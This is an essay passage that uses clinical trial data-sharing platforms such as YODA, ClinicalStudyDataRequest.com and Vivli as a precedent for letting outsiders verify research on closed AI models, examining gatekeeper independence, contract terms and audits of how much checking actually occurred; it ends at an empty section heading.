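# Restricted-access clinical trial data platforms as a precedent for verifying research on closed AI models

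## Trial data platforms and the problem of checking closed-model research

Clinical trial data platforms let outside researchers analyse the records of trials run by drug and device companies. The records describe individual patients, so the platforms restrict access. A researcher submits a proposal and, if reviewers accept it, signs a contract and usually works on the data in a remote computing space that prevents copying. Yale researchers founded one of the earliest platforms, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, in 2011, and several others followed over the next seven years.

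Trial data platforms respond to a problem of trust. A company tests its own product, publishes a favourable conclusion, and holds the data that could show the conclusion to be wrong. Regulators may see those data, but doctors and other scientists usually see only an article. AI developers publish research on similar terms. A developer may report that a new training method makes its model more honest, while keeping the model and its training records on its own machines. Anyone who proposes to give outsiders controlled access to such models can look at fifteen years of experience with trial data and ask how often researchers used their access to check companies' claims, how often the claims held up, and how independent the people who decided on access were.

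### What a trial leaves behind

Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor (the company or institution that runs the trial and holds its data) writes a protocol that sets out who may take part, what each group receives and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. An outsider with the protocol can compare the outcome the sponsor planned to measure with the one it later published. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, gives this as one reason to publish protocols, because access makes it harder to change the methods quietly or to report only selected outcomes. The comparison needs dated versions, because sponsors amend protocols, often for legitimate reasons. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, says that anyone trying to reproduce a trial needs both the version in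 force when the first patient enrolled and the version in force when the sponsor locked the data.

The statistical analysis plan comes next. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes the protocol, which gives the main features of the analysis, from the plan, which gives the full technical details. Statisticians finalise the plan before they learn which patients received which treatment. An outsider who has the plan can tell whether the sponsor chose an analysis in advance or picked it after seeing the results.

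Patient-level data, which record each participant rather than group averages, exist at different stages of processing. The raw data are scans, laboratory values and notes from visits. Trial staff interpret these, for example by deciding whether a patient's chest pain counted as a heart attack, then code and clean them, calculate further variables and lock the file. The Institute of Medicine committee called the result the analyzable data set. Outsiders can use it to recompute the published result and try other defensible methods, but it may not reveal a mistake made between the scan and the coded entry. The committee still advised against sharing raw data routinely, because of the burden and the risk to privacy, and preferred to release them case by case. Anyone who re-analyzes the locked file must therefore largely trust the sponsor's coding.

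Measures that protect patients can further limit what outsiders can check. Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney (2022), reviewers with long experience of pooling such records, point out in *Sharing individual participant data* that if a sponsor removes the dates, nobody outside can thoroughly check the randomisation or test whether outcomes such as time to death are consistent with the rest of the file.

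People checking the results also need the program that produced them from the data, since analysts make choices in code that do not appear in any plan. The Institute of Medicine committee described a case in which investigators used gene-expression tests to assign patients to treatments in three cancer trials sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health. The study team did not respond to outside scientists who asked for the code. When outside biostatisticians did get access, they found serious errors, but by then the trials had exposed patients to the risk of misclassification.

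A sponsor that wants marketing approval also writes a clinical study report, a long account for regulators that includes a detailed analysis of efficacy and the complete data on adverse events. Outsiders can use it to look for harms that an article left out and to see what evidence the regulator had. Although the analyses are the sponsor's own, Rydzewska and colleagues suggested that the report may offer more transparency than patient-level data that researchers can access only remotely. Trials that no one submits to a regulator may never produce such a report.

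The journal article comes last in this sequence, although sponsors can publish at any stage, and it contains only a small part of what the trial collected. From the article alone, a reader can check little more than whether the numbers agree with one another and with the public registry entry. Sometimes there is no article. The Institute of Medicine committee cited a study of 400 trials, 30 percent of which had no results either published or posted on the US registry four years after completion. For a proper check, the committee wanted outsiders to have what it called the full data package: the analyzable data set, the protocol and analysis plan with all their amendments, and the code.

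### Four uses of the same trial

Suppose a sponsor tests a heart-failure drug on 600 patients, giving half the drug and half a placebo. The article reports that 45 of the 300 patients on the drug (15 percent) were admitted to hospital within a year, against 66 of the 300 on placebo (22 percent), and concludes that the drug prevents admissions. During the year 33 patients dropped out, 24 of them from the drug group. The sponsor had no later information on them and counted them all as not admitted.

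A second team could rerun the sponsor's code on the sponsor's data. If they get 15 and 22 percent again, the article reports its own analysis accurately. A rerun can catch transcription errors and results from a different version of the file, but it cannot show that the analysis was good.

The team could instead re-analyse the data and make its own decisions. For example, it could assume that every patient who dropped out went into hospital. The figures would then be 69 of 300 and 75 of 300, or 23 and 25 percent. The gap would shrink from seven points to two, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. The assumption is harsh and the result does not refute the article, but it shows that the conclusion depends on what happened to 33 people, which rerunning the original analysis would not have revealed.

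Using trial data to answer a new question is different from checking the trial's original claim. A team might look at whether the drug works less well in patients with kidney disease, or pool the trial with five others to find the best dose. Such work can be valuable, and it needs the same access, contract and data as a check. But a paper on kidney disease can accept how the sponsor handled patients who dropped out without examining it, which leaves the support for the original claim unchanged.

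Finally, someone could run a new trial with 600 other patients. This would test whether the drug works, which is what doctors want to know, without needing the sponsor's data. But it would be slow and expensive, and a different result would not show whether the first analysis was faulty or the first sample was unrepresentative by chance.

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) names three of these activities reproduction (the same data and the same analysis), robustness (the same data and other justifiable analyses) and replication (independent data). Terms are looser in the literature on trial platforms, where a secondary analysis is any later study of existing trial data, whatever its question. It is useful to distinguish re-analyses, which test the trial's own published claim on the same data, from other secondary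 analyses. Rerunning the code is the narrowest form of re-analysis. The kidney study is a secondary analysis but not a re-analysis, so a platform could produce hundreds of papers like it without anyone checking a sponsor's claim.

These activities also produce different results in practice. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the best recent figures, which come from a US-funded programme of 865 researchers in social and behavioural science. Teams that repeated the original analysis of 143 papers got at least approximately the published result for 74 percent of them. In another set of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper chose their own methods; 74 percent of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34 percent came within a narrow margin of the original numerical result. New data supported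 the original finding in 49 percent of 164 papers. The samples differ and none consists of drug trials, so the percentages do not apply to them, but the warning against treating one kind of check as a substitute for another still holds.

### Checking rate and confirmation rate

Two numbers describe how well a body of published claims has stood up to outsiders. The checking rate is the share of published claims that anyone outside the sponsor has re-analysed. The confirmation rate is the share of those re-analysed claims whose conclusion held. If sponsors have published N claims, outsiders have re-analysed k of them, and h of the k held, then

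checking rate = k / N

confirmation rate = h / k

The checking rate is the share of published claims that outsiders re-analyse, and the confirmation rate is the share of re-analysed claims that hold. Because the denominators differ, neither rate limits the other. If outsiders re-analyse ten of 1,000 published claims and nine hold, the checking rate is 1 percent and the confirmation rate is 90 percent. If they re-analyse 600 and 300 hold, the checking rate is 60 percent and the confirmation rate is 50 percent.

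In the first case, nobody knows whether the 990 unchecked claims would hold, so the high confirmation rate is not good evidence about all 1,000. The share of all claims that would survive a re-analysis could be as low as h / N, if every unchecked claim would fail, or as high as (h + N − k) / N, if every unchecked claim would hold. That range is 0.9 to 99.9 percent in the first case and 30 to 70 percent in the second, so a reader learns far more from the second case despite its much lower confirmation rate.

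Checking ten claims chosen at random would narrow the range by giving some evidence about the rest, but re-analyses of trials seldom use random samples. Sceptics pick claims they already doubt, which lowers the confirmation rate, while sponsors may offer the trials they feel sure of, which raises it. Missing data and code also distort the results. In the social science programme, data were available for only 24 percent of 600 sampled papers, which limits how many anyone could check. Among the papers the teams tested, the Center for Open Science reports at least approximate success for 91 percent where the original authors had shared both data and code, and for 38 percent where the teams had to rebuild the data set from public sources. Some failures in the second group may reflect the difficulty of rebuilding the data rather than a fault in the paper.

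### From one company's request to a shared infrastructure

The YODA Project began when Medtronic, a medical device company, approached its founders at Yale, who had been studying how many trial results never reach the public. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), the company wanted an independent study to replicate its results for a bone-growth protein that it sold for back pain. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson staff, describes the arrangement. YODA commissioned two independent analyses of all the patient-level data, published and unpublished. After these were completed in 2013, it opened the data to other researchers. Johnson & Johnson's drug trials followed in October 2014, on a much larger scale and with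 no particular claim in dispute.

In May 2013 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) opened a system for requesting trial data on its own website, at first for global studies since 2007. Outside experts appointed by the company reviewed the proposals. GSK presented this as a step towards a system that an independent third party would run for many companies. A shared site, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, went live in January 2014 with GSK, Roche, Sanofi, ViiV Healthcare and Boehringer Ingelheim as its first sponsors, according to the site's own history in *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). GSK moved its data there, and more than 450 of its studies became available (GSK, 2014).

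Between those two launches, the American and European pharmaceutical trade associations, PhRMA and EFPIA (2013), agreed on a common baseline for the industry. They announced joint principles on 24 July 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2014. Under PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, companies voluntarily commit to share patient-level data on request with qualified researchers, for medicines approved in the United States and the European Union. They may refuse requests from competitors. The stated purpose is "legitimate scientific and medical research", and re-testing a company's own published results is not listed among the commitments.

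The Institute of Medicine's January 2015 report listed the reproduction of published findings among the reasons for sharing trial data, and cited well-known cases in which outsiders' re-analyses had led regulators to restrict a product or sponsors to withdraw it. Its committee recommended that sponsors share the data behind a published article within six months of publication, and the full data package within 18 months of a trial's completion, with separate timing for trials that support a regulatory application. The committee acknowledged that no body had the power to enforce these recommendations.

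Vivli, a nonprofit that grew out of a project at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, opened on 19 July 2018, as Healthcare Innovation's *Vivli Launches Clinical Research Data-Sharing Platform* (2018) reported. It was meant to be a single place to find and analyse trials, regardless of who had paid for them. Vivli began with 2,500 studies from 15 organisations, and by 1 October 2026 it had 8,711 studies from 59 contributors (Vivli, 2026).

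### Research on closed models

A large language model produces text using its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. A model is closed if the developer does not release its weights. The developer's staff can examine the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model, but most outsiders can only send text to the model through a programming interface and read its replies. If the developer reports that a training method cut deceptive answers from 8 percent to 1 percent, an outsider may be able to test the finished model but not the version from before the training, and so cannot measure the improvement. The outsider is in roughly the same position as a doctor who has the journal article on a clinical trial but not the trial's data.

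Even findings that require only a model's interface can be hard to repeat. A checklist for authors, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), accepts that access to a closed model may be limited but asks for "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". An interface provides such a path only while the model behind it stays the same. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains that a provider can update a closed model without documenting the change, after which nobody can independently replicate the earlier finding. Services that pass requests on to many models add another uncertainty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models an economics exam through one such service, notes that providers may serve the same weights in a compressed form. The experiment's reproducibility therefore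 rests on its finished panel of results and the log of how the author assembled it. A second team can re-analyse that panel, but it might not get the same answers if it queried the models again.

A secure research environment, a remote computing space where researchers can analyse material but not freely copy it out, could let outsiders work with a model's weights while the developer keeps control of them. On trial data platforms, similar restrictions make it harder for a second team to repeat a study. Geifman, Bollyky and colleagues (2015), in *Opening clinical trial data*, reported from their own requests to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com that researchers never receive the original data and that the platform's tools limit the analysis. Ross and colleagues described similar limits on the platform for Johnson & Johnson's data, along with difficulties in bringing in data from elsewhere. Because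 the first team cannot hand over its files, a second team needs its own approval and contract, and then access to the same data and software. This is laborious but possible with trial data, because the sponsor locked the file years ago and can keep a copy. An AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team studied, any earlier versions used for comparison, and the software and computing power to run them. If it kept only the current model, a second team could not repeat the experiment even after passing every review.

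## Contracts and panel records: who decides who may check a claim

A researcher who wants to re-analyse a trial first needs permission from whoever controls access to the data. YODA and Vivli are brokers independent of the trial's sponsor. They receive requests and either review them or arrange the review. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) is a portal that sponsoring companies set up and pay for to offer their own data. Some companies have used neither a broker nor a portal and have reviewed requests themselves. The arrangements differ most in what a sponsor can do about a request it dislikes.

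### One request through YODA

Suppose Johnson & Johnson made the heart-failure drug in the earlier example, and a second team wanted to know how much the 33 patients who dropped out affected the published result. The team would start from YODA's public list, which had more than 500 trials in January 2026, according to Yale School of Public Health's guide for applicants, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. The principal investigator must belong to an institution that can oversee research and sign contracts. The proposal states the trials, the question and the planned analysis. Team members also disclose their conflicts of interest and complete training on the contract. Unlike CSDR, YODA does not require a statistician. It accepts projects that only test an earlier result, because eligible research includes work that "confirms and validates previously conducted research".

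Several clinical investigators at YODA then review the proposal without seeing who wrote it or who is funding it. According to Ross and colleagues, the reviewers ask whether the scientific purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, and whether the requested data can answer the question. For the heart-failure team, the last point would depend on whether the file records when and why patients left. The reviewers consider the statistical methods only broadly and can send a proposal back for clarification. If they cannot judge its merit, they bring in experts with no ties to YODA or the company and consult a steering committee of outside specialists before deciding.

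The company also reviews the proposal, again without the names, in a step called due diligence. It checks whether it can share the data in de-identified form, whether the file contains the right variables, and whether someone is already doing a similar analysis. Overlap with the company's own work is not a ground for refusal. In one case the company warned that its cancer trials had not always recorded why patients failed screening, and the investigator went ahead anyway. Two other teams withdrew their requests and worked with Johnson & Johnson directly. Their research may have been good, but a team working with the sponsor no longer provides an outside check.

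YODA aims to decide on a request within 30 days. The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement, which sets out what the researcher may do with the data and publish from them. YODA aims to open access within another 30 days. The team works in a secure research environment for one year and can apply for more time. It must send YODA a copy of any manuscript before publication and make the findings public, preferably in a journal. If the team never publishes, YODA posts a summary of the results.

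YODA also posts the proposal, the company's due diligence assessment, any external reviews and its own decision, so readers can compare a re-analysis with what the research team said it would do.

If a trial is not on the list, the company assesses whether it can share the data, on legal, ethical and practical grounds. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 such trials and learned that 83 were unavailable, for reasons that included trials still in progress and co-owners who had not agreed to share. YODA's authority over requests therefore matters most for trials that the company has already agreed to make available.

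### Six tests of independence

A gatekeeper may be independent in its income, appointment or powers without being independent in all three. The table compares the four arrangements on six tests.

| Test | YODA | CSDR | Vivli | Company-run review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The companies whose data it offers | The sponsors | The sponsors pay panel fees through Vivli | The company |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | YODA | Not the sponsors, under the panel's charter | Vivli's secretariat, with the panel's chair | The company |
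| Who has the final say? | YODA | The panel, once a request has passed the sponsor's checks | The panel, if the sponsor uses it and does not decline first | Usually the company |
| Can the sponsor refuse? | Not if the trial is already available | Yes, before the panel's review | Yes, under its own sharing criteria | Yes |
| Who sees the manuscript before publication? | YODA | Some sponsors | Vivli and the sponsor | No common rule |
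| Are refusals public? | Yes, with the reviews | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | No common rule |

Industry money supports the gatekeeper on every platform compared here. Ross and colleagues state that the partner companies covered YODA's entire cost and that researchers paid nothing. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), Vivli signs the contracts with panel members and pays them, but it administers the fees on behalf of the companies. According to Clinical Study Data Request's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), CSDR's panel members have contracts with Anaqua, a software company that acts for all the sponsors. Members of both panels are paid per review, so they earn the same whether they approve or reject a request. Both charters also commit the companies to disclosing these payments. The obvious alternative is to charge researchers, who would then have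 to pay to check a claim.

YODA's dependence on a single client is harder to defend. In January 2026 its only partners were Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, the consumer-health business that Johnson & Johnson spun off in 2023. If both left, YODA would have no current partner's data to offer. An earlier partner, Medtronic, stopped offering its bone-growth data through YODA in the summer of 2015 because no one had requested them since January 2014. Low demand was a reasonable ground for stopping, but anyone who began to doubt the analyses in 2016 could no longer request the data through YODA.

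### How a sponsor can refuse

Clinical Study Data Request (CSDR) reviews each request in three stages, according to its *Review of Requests*. The panel's secretariat first confirms that the team includes a statistician and intends to publish. The sponsor then checks, among other things, whether the patients' consent covers the research, whether the data exist, and whether the project competes with the sponsor's own publication plan. The panel reviews only the requests that pass both checks. Under the charter, some sponsors may also veto a request "in exceptional circumstances" because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They must do so before the panel's review, and the portal publishes the veto with the sponsor's justification. Sponsors cannot overturn the panel's decision, and researchers cannot appeal if the panel rejects their request.

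Vivli follows a similar order, beginning with a "feasibility check" by the company. Its panel applies the same six criteria as CSDR's, including scientific rationale, qualifications and conflicts of interest. But companies choose whether to use the panel, and those that do not can approve another form of review. Some may also decline any request that falls outside their own data-sharing criteria, even if the circumstances are not exceptional. Vivli is the more independent organisation, but its rules give sponsors at least as much discretion as CSDR's. Law, Couturier and colleagues (2023), in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes"*, a comment by trial methodologists on planned British legislation, also say that on both platforms the company that developed the data may deny a request.

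The public record of refusals gives some idea of how sponsors have used this power. Most entries in Clinical Study Data Request's *Did Not Meet Requirements* have mundane explanations, such as researchers not asking for patient-level data or wanting measurements that the trial had never collected. Boehringer Ingelheim, Novartis and Bayer turned down four proposals between them because the work competed with their publication plans. None of the listed reasons is a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

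The list shows little sign of companies using the veto to stop awkward analyses, although it cannot include researchers who read the terms and never applied. The publication-plan rule should do little harm to a team that wants to re-analyse a published result. It matters more to researchers interested in an outcome that the sponsor measured but has not reported, because the sponsor can say that its own paper is on the way.

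Vivli publishes a similar list. In April 2026 it grouped refused projects by reason and gave the company, number of studies and title for each. Takeda, for instance, declined to provide two studies for a Cochrane review (a systematic review of the evidence) on treatments for fatigue in inflammatory bowel disease because the request was outside its sharing policy. Readers have to consult Takeda's policy to judge whether that reason was a good one.

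Some exclusions apply before anyone submits a proposal. GSK will not provide data where it sees a potential conflict of interest, a commercial purpose or a competitive risk, according to its entry in Clinical Study Data Request's *Sponsor Specific Details*. YODA rules out commercial use and litigation. These restrictions are understandable, since companies do not want to help with their rivals' research or supply evidence to people suing them. But a rival company or a plaintiff's expert often has the strongest motive to find a fault in a claim, and the money to look for it. The platforms leave the checking mostly to academics and public bodies.

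Companies that ran their own review had even more freedom. An early survey in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials shows how much company policies varied. AbbVie reviewed requests internally but let researchers appeal to an independent outside board, which made the final decision. Amgen also reviewed requests internally and consulted outside advisers "as appropriate". Bristol Myers Squibb used faculty from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic research centre, to review requests. AstraZeneca had posted no procedure and considered requests case by case.

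The best-known warning about this model also comes from AstraZeneca, which took nine months to refuse researchers' request for trial data on its antipsychotic drug quetiapine. One refusal doesn't show how often companies refuse, but it does show that without a broker to set a timetable, researchers can wait most of a year before learning that they have no project. *AstraZeneca PLC Forms a Board of Outside Scientists to Review Trial Data* (Vermes, 2015) reported in March 2015 that the company had created a board of outside clinicians and academics to assess requests. Outside reviewers are an improvement on a company's own staff, but AstraZeneca still set up the board that would judge requests for its data.

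### The people on the panels

GSK let a panel of outside experts decide who could use the data on its portal, but it appointed the first panel itself in 2013, and the members had received consulting fees or indirect support from the company. PharmaTimes, reporting on the portal's expansion to other companies, noted that researchers could not appeal against a rejection.

The sponsors responded by handing the panel to the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, which became its secretariat and appointed a new panel in 2015. The change was meant to reinforce the panel's independence from the companies, according to Wellcome Trust's *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed*. It directly addressed the problem of appointment, since Wellcome had its own money and no drug to defend, but the sponsors' checks still came before the panel's review.

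Wellcome was still the secretariat in March 2020, but under the February 2025 charter "an experienced independent consultant" does the work. (The portal's help page still names Wellcome.) The rules on appointment remain, and the secretariat has no vote on the steering group that runs the portal. But a single consultant has less influence than a major charity in a disagreement with the sponsors.

Reviewers' ties to industry can also come from the reviewing itself. In a disclosure attached to an article by So and Knoppers (2017), Bartha Knoppers reported payment for serving on the panels of both CSDR and Pfizer. This disclosure is proper and gives no reason to infer bias, but it does suggest that companies draw on a small group of experts, some of whom receive income from more than one sponsor. Each of the two panels has only four members, including the chair, so a single conflict could matter.

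YODA's defenders can point to stronger rules. YODA requires full authority over the release of data as a condition of any partnership, and a Johnson & Johnson executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials' *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing* that YODA has "final and full decision rights" on requests. YODA's reviewers do not know who is asking, so they cannot easily penalise a known critic. YODA also posts its reviews and the company's assessments, so outsiders can check some of this for themselves. Any case in which YODA released data over the company's objection should appear in those documents. Ross and colleagues do not describe such a case, and by August 2018 YODA had not rejected any request.

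The published evaluations of YODA deserve more caution. Company employees helped to write the overview by Ross and colleagues, the most detailed account of how the project works. Clinical Leader (2025), a trade publication, interviewed Joseph Ross of YODA together with Karla Childers of Johnson & Johnson for its look back on ten years of the partnership. Company authors know things about the data that no one at Yale could, and the overview names them openly. Their involvement does little harm to its factual claims, since readers can check these against the posted reviews and the standard contracts, which FPF (2023), a privacy think tank, confirms are public. It matters more for judgments, such as the paper's judgment that secure platforms have been "a reasonable technical means" of protecting data. A researcher who abandoned a project because of the platform might have judged them differently.

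### What the contracts permit

The researcher's institution signs a data use agreement with Yale to use YODA, and with Vivli to use Vivli. On Clinical Study Data Request (CSDR), the sponsor issues the contract, so a team checking a company's claim has to sign that company's contract. According to CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement*, researchers should not expect to negotiate it, because sponsors do not anticipate changing the terms and any delay will hold up access. Companies can normally enforce Vivli's contract too, although they do not sign it, because the standard agreement makes each one a third-party beneficiary (Vivli, 2025).

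All three contracts restrict the team to the analysis it proposed. This is a sensible rule for a re-analysis, since it stops people from trying one method after another until the sponsor's result disappears. But if the heart-failure team noticed something odd in the laboratory values, it would need approval before it could investigate.

YODA's one-year limit on access causes a related difficulty. A team can renew its access while the research continues, and for five years afterwards it can return to the data to verify what it published and answer questions. It needs a new application to run new analyses in that period. If the sponsor responds to a critical paper by saying that a different statistical model would have restored the original result, the critics have to apply again before they can test that claim, while the sponsor can test it immediately.

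The ban on using YODA data in litigation keeps an expert witness from requesting the data to test a safety claim in a lawsuit. Its scope is unclear. Ross and colleagues concede that "non-scientific use" is ambiguous, especially when commercial interests are involved, and say that the agreement relies on good faith. Because the ban covers use of the data, a court could presumably still hear about a re-analysis that researchers had done for scientific reasons and published.

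Researchers must also tell the company if they find a safety problem. At YODA this applies to notable safety results, because US law obliges manufacturers to report such findings to regulators. Vivli's contract is stricter. It gives a team 24 hours to report any new information that might affect the assessment of a product's risks, and the company may make the finding public before the team does. On CSDR, researchers must inform both the sponsor and the regulators. These duties protect patients, who should not have to wait for peer review. But for someone re-analysing a drug's harms, the safety problem may be the whole result, and the company can then prepare its reply while the researchers are still writing.

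Vivli's contract gives companies a second early look at a team's work. The team must submit its manuscript at least 30 days before sending it to a journal, and Vivli passes it to the companies whose data the team used. The companies may comment on its scientific accuracy, and the team may ignore those comments, but it must delete confidential information if asked. Confidential information includes trial protocols, reports and computer programs that the company provided. If a re-analysis found a difference between the protocol and the article, and the protocol was not already public, a company could in principle ask the team to remove the passage that showed the difference. On CSDR the terms vary, and some sponsors include a right to review the manuscript in advance.

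Since 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also limited transfers of Americans' health data to people and organisations linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Vivli's contract includes the rule. GSK declines requests from anyone the rule covers if the data include US patients, and warns that it may report the request to the department. The rule covers people who live mainly in those countries, so a statistician in Shanghai cannot check a GSK trial that enrolled Americans, however good the proposal is.

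### What the team receives, and where it must work

Access to a trial's data does not always include everything needed for a check. Of the 270 Johnson & Johnson trials on YODA's list in August 2018, 246 came with the data as collected, but only five with the data set prepared for analysis. The protocol was available for 256 and the statistical analysis plan for 243. A team could usually find out what the company had planned, but had to reconstruct variables that the company's statisticians had already calculated, and could introduce errors in doing so.

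CSDR's sponsors promise more on this point. GSK provides analysis-ready data for studies completed in or after 2007, and Novartis does too where they are available, according to its entry in *Sponsor Specific Details*. But neither company lists its analysis programs among the materials it shares, nor does Astellas in its entry. Without the code, a second team cannot simply rerun the original analysis.

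Novartis also withholds case narratives, medical images and the documents used to classify events in its trials, so a team has to accept the classifications. It also does not share interim data, even when a regulator has approved a drug based on them. Anyone who wants to examine the basis of such an approval has to wait until the trial is complete and its results are published.

Privacy measures alter the files further. GSK shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, up to a year in either direction, and uses a different amount for each patient. This preserves the time between a patient's first dose and first hospital admission but not the order in which patients joined the trial, so the randomisation is harder to check. GSK acknowledges that de-identification may prevent researchers from fully replicating its results.

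Most teams then have to analyse the data inside the secure environment. YODA's current platform offers standard statistical programs such as R and Stata, and researchers may upload additional data sets with approval. Ross and colleagues report that earlier users found the platform difficult to navigate and slow to learn, and that programs sometimes closed without warning and destroyed their work. Some users could not combine trials from different sources and had to use published averages instead. Others gave up because the platform could not run the specialised software they needed or because they lacked the statistical expertise to work within it. In a well-known case, the re-analysts of GSK's Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in adolescents, had to work by remote access.

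Outsiders can ask YODA for a direct copy of the data instead of using its platform. They must explain why only these data will do, why the platform cannot support the analysis, and how they will keep the files secure. YODA does not grant every request. In the Medtronic project, YODA sent approved researchers the de-identified files by default and required proof of destruction when the agreement ended. This was cheaper and let people use whatever software they liked. Ross and colleagues report no case of anyone redistributing data under either system. Only four teams requested the Medtronic files, too few to show that copying is safe, but the record also contains no evidence that the tighter system prevented any leaks.

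### The platforms in 2026

Clinical Study Data Request (CSDR) is still open, but it has lost much of its original purpose as a shared site for the industry. In March 2020 it had 13 drug companies and four research funders, including Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. GSK has sent all new requests to Vivli since 2023, although CSDR still lists GSK's older studies. CSDR now directs researchers who want Roche's or Bayer's data elsewhere. Novartis was still accepting requests through CSDR in June 2026. The panel decided on scientific merit, and Novartis kept the right to decline requests in exceptional circumstances. Novartis also lists studies on Vivli, according to Vivli's *Our Members*. Astellas was still on CSDR in March 2026. It reserves the same right to decline, and may also turn down enquiries about unlisted studies if preparing the data would cost too much.

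Vivli has taken over as the industry's common platform. In its *2025 Progress Report* (2025), its chief executive described plans for a European branch, Vivli EU. A company moving there from CSDR can keep an outside panel or choose another form of review. Because each contributor has its own sharing policy, two researchers with equally good proposals may get different answers depending on whose drug they want to check.

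YODA remains much smaller. It has kept the strictest rules on who decides on access, but they cover only data from Johnson & Johnson and its former consumer division.

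## Usage records and availability audits: how much checking took place

Before an outside researcher can check a company's claim about a drug, the company must open the trial to requests, the researcher must ask for the data, and a gatekeeper must agree. The researcher must then finish the work and publish it. Trials drop out at every step, and very few end up with a published check.

### Trials that were closed to requests

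*Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies* (Hopkins, Rowland and Sorich, 2018) examined 61 company-sponsored trials whose main results had appeared in leading medical journals in the second half of 2015. About two years after publication, the researchers searched each sponsor's website for a data sharing policy and asked whether an outsider could request the patient-level data. The sponsors confirmed that nine trials (15 percent) were open to requests and that 26 were not. The researchers could not get a clear answer on the other 26 within three months. Two late replies would raise the number open to requests to 11.

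For 48 of the 61 trials, American or European regulators had already approved the drug for the condition studied. Doctors could therefore prescribe many of these drugs based on results that outsiders had no confirmed way to re-analyse.

Of the 26 trials that sponsors ruled out, 15 belonged to companies that did not share patient-level data. Five were still following patients, and another five tested medicines that were still under regulatory review or lacked approval in either the United States or the European Union. The rule on follow-up matters most in cancer research, where a company may publish once it knows how long a drug holds back tumours, then follow the patients for years to learn whether they live longer. Two years after publication, 62 percent of the cancer trials in the sample had not reached their completion date. Hopkins and colleagues saw no clear reason to withhold the data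 behind a published result because follow-up on a secondary outcome was unfinished. A sponsor that publishes during a trial has already accepted some risk that outsiders will disturb it, which weakens that risk as a reason the sponsor might give for withholding the data.

Hopkins and colleagues cite an earlier audit of large trials of heart medicines, which also found 15 percent (9 of 60) open to requests. Some of those trials had finished 14 years before the audit, so the age of the trials does not explain the low figure.

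*Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (Goldacre, Lane and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the policies of 42 companies and found that 22 of the 23 it examined from the industry's top 25 had a policy of sharing patient-level data. Only one of those policies covered trials of unlicensed medicines and unapproved uses. In Hopkins and colleagues' sample, companies in the top 25 had a policy for 93 percent of their trials but confirmed that only 23 percent were open. Counting policies therefore greatly overestimates how many trials outsiders can check.

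### Whether public ranking changed the policies

Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies*, tried to improve company policies as well as measure them. They scored 12 large companies that had won US approval for a new drug in 2015. For full marks, a company had to register its trials, offer analysis-ready data with supporting documents, explain how to request them, commit to a deadline, and report each year how many requests it had received and what it had decided. Three of the 12 companies met all of these requirements.

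The researchers then sent each company the findings about its policy and gave it 30 days for corrections and changes before publishing a ranking. Three companies changed their policies. AstraZeneca committed to reporting the number and outcome of requests, Novartis set timelines for sharing, and Gilead expanded its policy substantially. The number of companies meeting the standard rose from three to four, and the median score rose from 63 to 80 percent.

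This is modest evidence that ranking works. The study had no comparison group, and Miller and colleagues could not confirm that Gilead was responding to them. Some companies seem not to have cared about their rank, as three finished in the bottom third of the project's overall transparency rankings for both 2014 and 2015, and two of those still had no data sharing policy. More importantly, the researchers scored mainly what companies promised. They did not test how easily anyone could get the data or whether the files were any good, so a company could earn full marks even if no outsider had ever re-analysed one of its trials.

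Goldacre and colleagues also sent their findings to the companies. Several promised changes, and some made them immediately. Companies will apparently fix a gap in a written policy when someone points it out and the fix is easy, but sharing the data from a particular trial is harder.

More recent audits have found wider access, at least for cancer drugs. *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines* (Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, 2022) examined 304 trials that supported US approvals over ten years and found that 136 of them, or 45 percent, were eligible for sharing. Of the 168 ineligible trials, 89 were ineligible because follow-up was unfinished. The 45 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 15 percent, because the newer sample contained only cancer trials and included drugs that had been on the market for a decade.

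Data from eligible trials can still be unavailable. In AJMC's *Data sharing from cancer drug trials falls short of promises*, Natansh Modi recalled that companies had declared data ineligible in ways that did not match their own policies. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that researchers testing access obtained patient-level data for 70 of 91 trials of approved cancer medicines. Companies refused to share data from the other 21. The data and supporting documents they did share varied in completeness, so some of the 70 datasets may have been of little use for checking.

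### From the list to the data

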